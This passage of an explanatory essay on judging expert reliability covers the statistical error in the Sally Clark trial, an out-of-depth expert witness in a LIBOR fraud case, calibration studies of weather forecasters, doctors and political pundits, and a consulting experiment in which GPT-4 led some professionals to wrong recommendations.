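Dawid likewise thought it hard to rule out a figure of 1 in a million.

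The "once a century" claim was also wrong because Meadow applied the risk for families with none of the three factors to all 700,000 births a year. The overall rate in the study was 0.768 per 1,000 births, or about 1 in 1,300. Squaring that gives about 1 in 1.7 million, or one case every two or three years, even if the deaths are independent. Joyce Epstein, who ran a charity for bereaved families, said in The Lawyer's *The numbers game* that the charity heard from at least one family a year that had lost two infants. Some of those deaths may have had a known cause, but anyone who called the charity would have had reason to doubt Meadow's figure.

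### Why a correct figure would not have settled the case

Even if the figure of 1 in 73 million had been right, it would have been the chance, before either boy was born, that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to cot death. The jury had to decide how likely it was that Clark had killed the boys, given that both had died. Treating the first probability as the probability of innocence is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

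Dawid shows the mistake by applying Meadow's calculation to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, the authorities later classified 14 as murdered in their first year. Squaring this rate, as Meadow had squared the rate for cot death, gives about 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders in one family. If a tiny probability were enough to rule out two cot deaths, this one would rule out two murders even more firmly, and there would be no explanation left for the deaths.

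Dawid solves this by comparing the explanations with each other. For illustration, he supposes that two cot deaths happen in 1 family in 5 million and two murders in 1 family in 15 million. Among 150 million families like the Clarks, about 30 would then lose two babies to cot death and about 10 to murder. If those are the only possible causes, a family that has lost two babies has a 30 in 40 chance, or 75%, of having lost them to cot death. The medical evidence then shifts these odds, just as an expert's endorsement does in Goldman's calculation. If the doctors' findings were five times as likely after murder as after cot death, the odds of murder would rise from 1:3 to 5:3, a probability of 62.5%.

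Those numbers are invented, but the mathematician Ray Hill tried to estimate the real ones. He calculated that two deaths in a randomly chosen family were about ten times more likely to be cot deaths than murders, according to CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statistician*.

One objection from philosophy to the statisticians' advice is that murders in the same family are not independent either, and that the dependence may be much stronger than for cot deaths, since a parent who has killed one baby is far more likely than others to kill another. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a second murder after a first is 1 in 100. The 1996 rate for a single murder is about 1 in 46,000, so two murders would happen in about 1 family in 4.6 million. That would make them about twice as likely as two cot deaths at 1 in 9 million. Official counts may also miss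 murders that doctors recorded as cot deaths.

This objection does not make Meadow's figure valid, and Dawid himself warned that estimates for murder would be just as uncertain as those for cot death. But it does bear on who was competent. Statisticians could say that the court had to compare two probabilities, but estimating how often parents kill a second child also takes knowledge of crime and medicine. This is one of Ballantyne's hybridised questions, and a statistician who supplied all the numbers alone would also risk trespassing.

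### Who noticed, and when

The defence called Professor Berry, a pathologist who had helped edit the study, and he told the jury that squaring the figure was an oversimplification. The judge warned jurors that courts do not convict people on statistics and that one cot death in a family does not rule out another. But he did not tell them that the calculation was wrong, so a juror could follow the warning and still believe that the odds were 1 in 73 million. The defence had not objected when Meadow gave that figure. In November 1999 the jury convicted Clark by 10 votes to 2.

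People outside the court saw the error quickly. Hill remembers shouting in bewilderment when he heard the figure in a news report, and told Times Higher Education (*Acquittal was just a chance in 73 million*) that seeing the error took only a clear head, not formulae. On 1 January 2000, less than two months after the verdict, Watkins (2000) wrote in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *Conviction by mathematical error?*, that the figure "seriously misunderstands probability theory" and that the conviction was unsafe. As a director of public health, Watkins was used to thinking about death rates across a population.

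The judges at Clark's first appeal, in October 2000, agreed that the figure was no help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, and called it a distraction. But they thought the exact number hardly mattered, because the prosecution's broad point was that repeated cot deaths are very rare. They also rejected the complaint that Meadow had gone beyond his expertise, since he had based his conclusions on the medical evidence. They considered the case against Clark "overwhelming" and dismissed the appeal.

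The Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised the calculation in October 2001. In the *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), the society's president told the minister responsible for the courts that a medical expert had made a "serious statistical error", and expressed concern that the appeal judges had been content with written submissions from the statisticians.

Clark won her second appeal in January 2003 on different grounds. Her supporters had found hospital records showing that a laboratory had detected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several samples from Harry's body, including his cerebrospinal fluid, which is normally sterile. The fluid also contained white blood cells that can be a sign of infection. Williams had known about these results since early 1998 but had told neither the prosecution nor the defence. One specialist told the court that infection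 was the most likely cause of death, another disagreed, and the judges found both impressive. They quashed the conviction for Harry's murder because the jury might have reached a different verdict if it had heard this evidence. The conviction for Christopher's murder was also quashed, since that case depended on the case about Harry.

Clark was therefore freed because a pathologist had failed to disclose results in his own field. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a summary for London criminal lawyers, the court thought the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal, but did not have to decide this. Prospect's *Meadow is innocent* puts more weight on the pathology, and quotes an appeal judge's view that the jury would have convicted even without the statistical error. Nobody can know what persuaded the jurors, but the doctors disagreed so much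 that a statistic that implied near certainty could easily have influenced them.

The jurors came close to exposing what Williams had left out when they asked whether there were blood tests for Harry. Prosecuting counsel, who did not know about the results, gave an incomplete answer and said that Williams could confirm it. Williams returned to the witness box and said that a sample had gone for toxicology and that some of it would have gone for viral studies. The Court of Appeal found his answers factually accurate but thought it remarkable that he had not mentioned the abnormal results. Without medical training, the jurors had asked a good question but did not know enough to see that the answer was incomplete.

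Meadow's regulator struck him off in July 2005 (Mondaq, *I'm an expert get me out of here*), and the High Court reversed this in February 2006. In October, the Court of Appeal rejected the finding of serious professional misconduct, but on only one of the two grounds that had succeeded in the High Court (Peacock and Foster, 2006, *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow*).

### A banking expert learning by text message

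LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate, calculated each day from banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. Traders whose profits depended on it could gain if their bank slightly raised or lowered its estimate. Pabon, a trader in the New York office of Barclays, had requested such changes. In June 2016 a jury at Southwark Crown Court in London convicted him of conspiracy to defraud, also by 10 votes to 2. The central issue was whether he had acted dishonestly.

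The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecuted the case, had hired Rowe to explain banking to the jury. He had worked in finance from 1989 to 2000 and then became a professional expert witness. In *Pabon, R v* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepts that he had general expertise in banking but finds that it did not extend to short-term interest rate (STIR) trading, which some of the defendants' e-mails concerned.

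The defence lawyers suspected this before the trial. They asked the judge to exclude or restrict Rowe's evidence because he had never traded interest rate derivatives, worked on a cash desk or submitted a LIBOR rate. The SFO replied that Rowe had signed a declaration that he understood his duties, and that he had already testified in two LIBOR trials, apparently without any challenge to his expertise. The judge let him testify because he thought Rowe did know about banking, unlike an orthopaedic specialist testifying on cardiology, and he expected cross-examination to expose any gaps.

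The ruling was reasonable given what the judge knew, but it gave Rowe's earlier appearances too much weight. For Goldman, the best evidence about an expert is a record of answers that turned out to be right. Rowe's answers had only gone unchallenged, and much of his evidence was uncontroversial background that lawyers had little reason to test. Pabon's barrister also kept his cross-examination short because he had nothing to show that Rowe was out of his depth, and the defendants had no expert of their own for the judge to compare with Rowe.

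Rowe's messages showed that he was giving evidence about trading he did not fully understand. In the month before he testified, he exchanged about 60 texts with Signe Biddle, an interest rate derivatives trader, and 27 with Michael Zapties, head of rates trading at the bank HSBC. On 13 April 2016, at the end of his first day of evidence, the judge told him not to discuss the case with anyone. Within an hour he texted Biddle, offering her 30 minutes of paid work that evening to help him interpret an e-mail about short-term interest rate (STIR) trading. "I don't know the usual trades STIR people put on but I am learning", he wrote. He also complained that he had to explain a few e-mails and "look knowledgeable". By the time he resumed his evidence the next day, he had exchanged 26 texts or e-mails with the two traders, which he did not mention in court.

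These messages came to light in March 2017, at the retrial of two of Pabon's co-defendants on whom the first jury had not reached a verdict. Their lawyers pressed for disclosure while Rowe was giving evidence. He first handed over e-mails showing that a partner in his firm had drafted parts of his report. He then handed over the text messages over a weekend. One defendant's legal representative telephoned Biddle and Zapties, who both said that Rowe had not told them he was an expert witness in a criminal trial.

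Under cross-examination, Rowe admitted that he had been "at the edge" of his expertise and had probably only glanced at the rules he had certified reading. When he asked what else he was supposed to do as an expert, the barrister replied that he should have told the SFO it was not his field. The judge told the jury that an expert may consult colleagues to add to expertise he already has, as long as he records whom he asked, but may not use them to become an expert in a subject he knows nothing about. The judge also suggested that they might find it safer to ignore Rowe on STIR trading. The jury acquitted both men.

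Pabon appealed, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal condemned Rowe's conduct but upheld the conviction, because Rowe's failings had not affected the question of dishonesty. Pabon's defence did not depend on the technical details of STIR trading, other witnesses from Barclays could have explained them, and the trial judge had barely mentioned Rowe when summing up.

The Court of Appeal has since quashed Pabon's conviction for an unrelated reason. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two other traders' convictions because the trial judges had misdirected the juries. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, found the same problem in Pabon's case and referred it back to the Court of Appeal, which quashed his conviction and four others on 7 October 2026 (CCRC, 2026). The SFO did not oppose the appeals, according to ABC News' *5 traders jailed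 for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026).

### The duty to declare one's limits

English law's main remedy is to require experts to declare the limits of their expertise. In *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 dispute over a ship's insurance, Mr Justice Cresswell listed the duties of expert witnesses, including making clear when a question falls outside their expertise. Rule 19.2 of the Criminal Procedure Rules, as the Court of Appeal quoted it in 2018, imposes a similar duty. Experts must define their areas of expertise, both in the report and in the witness box, and must tell the court when the answer to a question would fall outside them. This duty overrides any obligation to whoever is paying them.

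Rowe knew the limits of his knowledge, so the rule would have worked if he had obeyed it. The SFO blamed his failure of integrity rather than its own procedures. The judges replied that there was "no room for complacency" and that those who hire experts must satisfy themselves that the experts have the necessary expertise. A signed declaration is weak evidence of that expertise, since an expert can sign one without reading the rules.

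Meadow is a harder case, because the duty depends on experts recognising the limit of their expertise. He was answering counsel's question about a study of infant deaths, a subject he knew well, and he told the court that the study contained the calculation. Multiplying two numbers is so simple that it is easy to miss that deciding whether to multiply them is a statistical judgement. The Open University counts overstepping his expertise as one of his three major errors, but the judges at the first appeal had rejected much the same complaint. They had months to consider the question and still did not see that he had passed the limit, so it is optimistic to rely on a witness to notice it while testifying.

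A disclaimer may not be enough. If Meadow had added that he was not a statistician, the jury would still have heard "1 in 73 million" and would have had no better number to replace it. The trial judge's warning had the same weakness, and the first appeal court saw some substance in the worry that jurors might have concentrated on the figure. Dawid's statement is a better model because a reader can tell which parts to rely on. He says that he has no expertise to evaluate the medical evidence, labels his illustrative figures as artificial, and shows how someone with real estimates could use the method.

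The alternative is to exclude the evidence. In 2018 the Court of Appeal said that opinion from outside a witness's expertise is of no use to a jury and damages trust in experts. It also cited an earlier warning that if the prosecution calls a barely qualified witness, the defendant may have to disprove evidence that the jury should never have heard. That warning seems the best argument against relying on disclaimers. However, exclusion can go too far. English courts do not require experts to have acquired their skill professionally, and excluding Rowe entirely would have deprived the jury of his competent explanations of basic banking.

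Excluding such evidence also depends on the judge recognising that an expert has left his field. Pabon's trial judge could not tell from Rowe's career how much Rowe knew, but he did exclude one of his opinions. Shortly before testifying, Rowe had added to his report that no trader at a major bank could have been unaware that LIBOR had to be set independently, which bore directly on dishonesty. The judge excluded this opinion because Rowe had given no detailed analysis to support it and had apparently not researched what was happening at Barclays at the time. The Court of Appeal later said that Pabon's appeal might have gone very differently if the jury had heard it. The judge only had to ask what the opinion was based on, not decide whether it was true. The same question would have exposed the weakness in Meadow's figure, because nothing in the study showed that the two deaths were independent.

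### What someone had to know

Everything needed to find Meadow's error was available in open court. Finding it required knowing when it is valid to multiply probabilities, which is school mathematics, and suspecting that brothers might share a risk. Many people outside the court knew this, and Berry said something close to it in the witness box. The difficulty was getting the judges to treat the error as important.

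Catching Rowe required no mathematics and little knowledge of banking. His work history gave the defence good grounds for suspicion, but it could not show whether he had learned about STIR trading in some other way. The messages could show that, but only he and the people he wrote to had them. Even a specialist listening in court might not have caught him, because real traders had helped him with his answers. At the 2018 appeal, the SFO pointed out that Pabon's lawyers had still not identified anything fundamentally wrong in Rowe's evidence.

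## Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts: when confidence can be believed

A court seldom finds out whether an expert witness was right, so neither the witness nor the judge can learn how far to trust the witness's confidence. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Since 1965, those at the US National Weather Service have also expressed their confidence to the public nationwide as a probability of rain, and researchers have checked those probabilities against rain gauges. Other researchers have studied doctors deciding whether patients had pneumonia, and experts predicting political events. The three groups differed greatly in how well their confidence matched the outcomes, and this seems to have less to do with their ability or training than with the questions they had to answer.

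### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose two forecasters cover the same 100 days, 30 of them rainy. The first says 30% every day. The squared error is 0.7² = 0.49 on each rainy day and 0.3² = 0.09 on each dry one, so the score is (30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09)/100 = 0.21. The second says 70% on 20 days, of which 14 are rainy, and 20% on the other 80, of which 16 are rainy. The squared errors total 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.2 over the 20 days and 16 × 0.64 + 64 × 0.04 = 12.8 over the 80 days, so the score is 17/100 = 0.17.

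Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one is 1 unit of bother and getting wet is 4, so an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 25%. People who listen to the first forecaster carry one every day, for a total of 100 units. Those who listen to the second carry one on 20 days and get wet on 16, for a total of 20 + 64 = 84.

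Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, set out how the score divides into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often it rains. If the share of rainy days is *r*, it equals *r*(1 − *r*), here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calibration error and resolution are both calculated by grouping the days by the probability the forecaster stated. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the group's share of rainy days, averaged over all the days. Resolution is the squared gap between the group's share of rainy days and the overall share, averaged in the same way. For the second forecaster, resolution is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.04, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.17.

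The table adds two forecasters who sort the days in the same way as the second but express more confidence.

| Forecaster | Stated on 20 days (14 rainy) | Stated on 80 days (16 rainy) | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the average | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Calibrated | 70% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.186 |
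| Certain | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Anyone who has the overconfident forecaster's record can correct the forecasts by reading 90% as 70% and 10% as 20%. A similar correction wouldn't help the forecaster who always says 30%, because those forecasts don't distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. The forecaster who is always certain is right on 78 days out of 100, more than the 70 from predicting dry weather every day, but still has the worst score because each of the 22 errors carries a full-point penalty.

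### Rain in St. Louis, temperatures in Denver

Allan Murphy of the National Center for Atmospheric Research and Robert Winkler of Indiana University's business school ran several early studies of forecasters at work. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975), 14 forecasters at the Weather Service's St. Louis office recorded probabilities on 257 shifts between November 1972 and March 1973. Each shift's forecasts covered three 12-hour periods, which gave 771 sets of forecasts.

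For one question, the forecasters estimated the probability of measurable rain at a typical point in the area, as they did for the public every day. Their average forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the observed frequency, 22.7%. Their low probabilities were slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low, so they were, if anything, a little too cautious.

The researchers also asked for the probability of rain *somewhere* in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 gauges. The same forecasters, on the same shifts, gave 24.0% on average, but it rained somewhere in 33.2% of the periods. In 59 of the 771 sets, they gave a lower probability for rain somewhere in the area than for rain at one particular gauge inside it. Those two probabilities can't both be right, since rain at the gauge is rain in the area. Someone who knew no meteorology could have caught this mistake by comparing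 the two numbers.

Lack of practice is one likely cause, and Winkler and Murphy suggested that feedback might correct the problem. The forecasters may also have confused the two questions, though the forms they filled in defined both. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official meaning of a rain probability, while 35.6% preferred it to mean the chance of rain anywhere in the area.

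Temperature forecasts gave a similarly mixed result. In *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975), nine forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee attached probabilities to temperature ranges, at a time when the Weather Service published temperature forecasts without probabilities. Five forecasters chose ranges they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. In Denver the ranges contained it 45.5% and 73.5% of the time, and in Milwaukee 53.9% and 79.4%. The ranges were also fairly narrow. In Denver the 50% range averaged 6.2°F, compared with 14.8°F for a range based on past records for the month.

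The other four forecasters had to use ranges of 5°F and 9°F and say how likely each was to be right. They were overconfident, especially in Denver, where they gave average probabilities of 60% and 80% but were right 46% and 66% of the time. With only two such forecasters in each city, their overconfidence may reflect the individuals, but it could also mean that good calibration depends on how the question is asked. Years of experience did not predict who did well, and the forecaster who seemed to do best had 1.5 years, the least of the nine.

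Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature. A 1981 review of calibration research, summarised in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found that people were overconfident in most other tasks, and more so the harder the task was. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%, and training helped only a little.

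### Looking further ahead

Forecasters know less about the weather three days ahead than about tomorrow's, but they can stay calibrated by moving their forecasts closer to the average frequency of rain. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who knows nothing else can say 30% every day. To check whether forecasters make this adjustment, Bickel and colleagues had almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 places in the United States, from November 2008 to October 2010.

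The researchers used a skill score, the share of the base-rate uncertainty that a forecaster removes. For the calibrated forecaster in the table, it is 0.04/0.21, or 19%. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service removed 47% of the uncertainty one day ahead and 33% three days ahead. At three days, its resolution was lower and its forecasts were closer to the average, but its calibration error was still small. Most of its probabilities failed a strict statistical test of calibration, but with so many forecasts, even a small gap between forecast and observed frequency is enough to fail. The researchers also had to count missing probabilities as 0%, although the service usually left out 10% as well, so its forecasts probably looked lower than they were.

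Forecasts from two private companies became more decisive at about the point where they stopped being useful. Human forecasters at The Weather Channel adjusted its forecasts up to six days ahead but left those for days seven to nine to the computer. In the warmer half of the year, its forecasts for days eight and nine strayed further from the average chance of rain than its forecasts for the next day. They also had negative skill, meaning that assuming the average chance of rain would have been more accurate. Forecasts from the other company, CustomWeather, became much bolder at day seven, which is also where their skill turned negative. A viewer who knew only that next week's weather is harder to predict than tomorrow's could have found this pattern suspicious.

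### Doctors judging pneumonia

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) studied doctors treating patients who might have pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded sensibly to how informative the presence or absence of each symptom was, and appeared to take proper account of how common pneumonia was.

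The doctors' calibration was poor, but they could still tell more likely cases from less likely ones. If their overestimate is consistent, a clinic that keeps records can correct for it, as with the overconfident forecaster, but a patient who hears one figure from one doctor can't, because the patient doesn't know how much to subtract.

Because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, doctors have a reason to act at a lower probability. This may also be why they overestimated the probability itself, though it doesn't justify doing so. Most doctors did have a probability above which they acted as if the patient was ill. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that this threshold differed a good deal between doctors, so two who agreed about a patient's chance of having pneumonia might disagree about what to do. A patient who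 wants to know how sure the doctor is should ask for the probability as well as the recommendation, because a doctor who thinks pneumonia unlikely can still firmly recommend an X-ray.

### Political forecasts

For a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked highly educated and experienced experts for long-term forecasts of political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), after fifteen years the experts' long-term political forecasts were clearly no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

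Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. If experts and newspaper readers forecast equally well, expertise adds nothing, but both groups might still know something. Either way, someone choosing an advisor has no reason to pay for an expert's long-range forecast or to be impressed by the expert's confidence in it.

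### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote their article after several years trying to find out where they disagreed. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually by thinking of a single plan and checking it in their heads. Other researchers in Klein's tradition studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how they knew.

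They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, but there are probably no public signs of where a share price will go next, because buyers would already have acted on them. A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but skill still improves their results. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by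 feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His predictions came true, which must have made him more confident.

Forecasting tomorrow's rain offers both a regular environment and feedback on past judgments, while long-term political forecasting offers neither. Diagnosing pneumonia is somewhere in between. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, but a clinic doctor may never hear that a patient went home and got better, so a habit of overestimating the chance of pneumonia could persist.

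Their view of confidence is bleaker. People feel confident when their information fits together, whether or not it is any good, so several flimsy pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make them very certain. People also can't tell from the experience of having an intuition whether it came from skill or from a rough guess. One of their examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5, as a few seconds' arithmetic would show, but about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

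This is consistent with the findings on weather forecasters, whose stated confidence was accurate. They had spent years giving probabilities and seeing the results, so they had learned what 70% should mean for rain in their area. Confidence is informative in people who have had that kind of practice. A listener therefore has to establish an advisor's expertise on the question before relying on their confidence, because confidence alone doesn't identify experts.

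Kahneman and Klein think that people present overconfident judgements too assertively, and that listeners are likely to believe them more than they should. Listeners can judge an advisor's confidence better if they can see how the advisor's answers turned out, although one mistake does not prove much. Suppose that an advisor always claims to be 90% sure, and that the listener thinks it equally likely that the advisor is right 90% of the time or only 70%. A wrong answer is three times as likely if the advisor is right only 70% of the time (30% against 10%), so one mistake moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of overconfidence. Each right answer multiplies those odds by 7/9, so it takes about four or five right answers to bring them back to even. If the advisor had always claimed to be 100% sure, a single mistake would have proved overconfidence.

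### Experts with gaps

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions perform well. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the results.

| Performed well | Performed poorly | Appeared on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

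Shanteau found that experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and they had plenty of experience. They also did better at judging things that stay the same during the assessment, such as soil, than at judging people, who often change. Prestige and length of training don't explain the difference, since psychiatrists did worse than livestock judges despite studying for far longer.

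The professions on both lists matter most here, because their members are better at some tasks than others. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures, such as how much customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap, although both judgements use much the same information.

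Klein and his co-author had different examples in mind. Klein was thinking of experts who do their usual job in an unusual situation, such as firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. He believes that good experts often notice that something is off because they have learned to read the warning signs in the situation itself. Some doctors, for example, realise that a case fits no familiar pattern and start looking for the diagnosis deliberately.

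Kahneman was thinking of professionals who take knowledge that serves them well for one purpose and use it for another. An intelligence analyst may know a great deal about a conflict and often see predictions about the next week confirmed. Feedback on ten-year predictions arrives late, if at all, and is hard to interpret. The analyst's short-term successes create confidence that carries over to the long-term question, and the change is hard to notice because the conflict is the same. Meadow made this kind of mistake when he went from explaining infant deaths to calculating their probability, a different task on the same subject.

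Kahneman and Klein say that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgements outside their competence. Their work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, and they know which colleagues would be better to ask. A structural engineer, for example, may send a client to another who works with different materials. But even weather forecasters don't always recognise their limits. In the St. Louis study, when researchers put a slightly different question on the form, the forecasters answered it, and their answers were much too low.

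### What a novice can ask

A novice can use these conditions without knowing the field by asking an expert how often they answer this kind of question and how soon they find out whether they were right. Both questions have to be about the task, not the profession. It is more useful to ask a financial analyst how often they judge whether a share is underpriced, and when they learn whether they were right, than to ask how long they have been an analyst, though the question about experience would get a more impressive answer. If asked how often he had traded short-term interest rates, Rowe would have had to answer "never".

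The typhoid story suggests also asking how the expert would find out about a mistake, because even long experience doesn't correct the kinds of error an expert cannot discover. College admissions officers, for example, can follow the students they admit, but they seldom learn how the rejected ones would have done.

The conditions apply to intuition, so an expert who doesn't meet them can still deserve belief if the answer comes from a sound calculation. For example, an astronomer can predict an eclipse in a town where they have never predicted one before. When an answer comes from calculation, the novice should ask what the method is and how well it has worked elsewhere.

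If the answers are discouraging, a formula may be a better advisor than another expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the humans did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency, because people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. But a rule is only available if someone has built one for the question from enough similar cases, and even the rules that outperformed people were often wrong.

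One objection is that this approach rates kinds of question rather than individual answers, so the novice still can't tell which answers are wrong.

Sorting questions by kind helps a lot when an advisor's competence is uneven. Suppose an advisor answers 100 questions and gets 75 right: 48 out of 50 on a familiar kind and 27 out of 50 on an unfamiliar kind. The user gains 1 unit from each right answer and loses 3 from each wrong one. Following all the advice gains 75 − 75 = 0. Following only the advice on familiar questions gains 48 − 6 = 42, and the user needs to know only which kind each question is. Finer sorting can help more, as when forecasts of rain at one point are separated from forecasts of rain anywhere in the area. But if the categories become too narrow, the expert has no record in them.

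On familiar kinds of question, the novice can use the expert's own doubts as a guide. If the expert has learned from feedback to state probabilities accurately, the novice can act on an answer given with 95% confidence and check one given with 55%. Asking for a probability is therefore most useful on questions where the expert already deserves some trust.

Listeners will still miss some errors. It stayed dry on six of the 20 days when the calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, and no question from a listener could have identified those days in advance. An unusual case that looks routine is more dangerous, because the expert's record on ordinary cases makes everyone less likely to check. A patient who knows something unusual about their own case, such as a recent trip abroad or a rare condition in the family, should mention it even if the doctor doesn't ask, because it may show the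 doctor that the usual pattern does not apply.

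## Professionals using AI on tasks it could not do

Sorting questions into familiar and unfamiliar kinds works fairly well with human experts, because people broadly agree on which tasks are alike and which are harder. It works less well with language models, which may do excellent work on one task and fail on another that any professional would consider no harder. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) named this uneven edge of AI ability the "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

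The experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. It used GPT-4, then the most capable model available and now several generations old. The participants were consultants doing the kind of work they did every day, so unlike the jurors at Sally Clark's trial, they could have judged the answers on their merits. But many who used GPT-4 submitted wrong answers that they would probably have avoided without it.

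### How the researchers chose the tasks

The 758 consultants were mostly early in their careers. Senior BCG staff designed two sets of tasks to be realistic and about equally complex, and the researchers tested and revised them several times to make sure GPT-4 could do one set but not the other.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. They had to produce 18 things, including a list of ideas, a breakdown of the footwear market and a press release. GPT-4 could do all this well from simple instructions.

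The others worked on a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of figures and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. For example, a brand's sales might be growing fastest in the spreadsheet, while a manager mentions in passing that the growth came from one large order that will not be repeated. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, figures and interviews together.

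The consultants first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training from videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Consultants could improve their bonus by doing well, but not by finishing early.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
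| Shoe project: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: how coherent and persuasive, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 helped with every type of work in the shoe project, and helped the weaker consultants most, but it did harm on the brand case. Of the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for that case, 85 gave a wrong recommendation. Going by the error rate of those who worked alone, about 38 of them would have been wrong anyway, so GPT-4 probably led about 47 people, or nearly one in five, into a mistake. The other 159 got the answer right, so most users either noticed the problem or worked the case out for themselves.

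The researchers chose this one case because GPT-4 failed on it, so the results don't measure how often AI harmed consultants' ordinary work. They do show that people who are good at a task can do it worse with a tool that is bad at it, even when they are free to ignore the tool's answer.

### Why trained consultants followed a wrong analysis

The consultants had the skills to solve the brand case, since 84.5% of those without AI did so. To catch GPT-4's mistake, they had to see which evidence its answer had left out, which meant reading the interviews closely and thinking about how those interviews affected the figures. Someone who already has a well-organised answer has less reason to do this, particularly when the spreadsheet looks complete. The shorter working times suggest many consultants skipped some of the reading, though the experiment did not establish what they skipped.

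Over 100 cases, professionals using GPT-4 without training would have saved about 11 hours and made about 14 more wrong recommendations. That is roughly 50 minutes saved for each extra mistake, far too little to justify the mistake if it leads a company to invest in the wrong brand.

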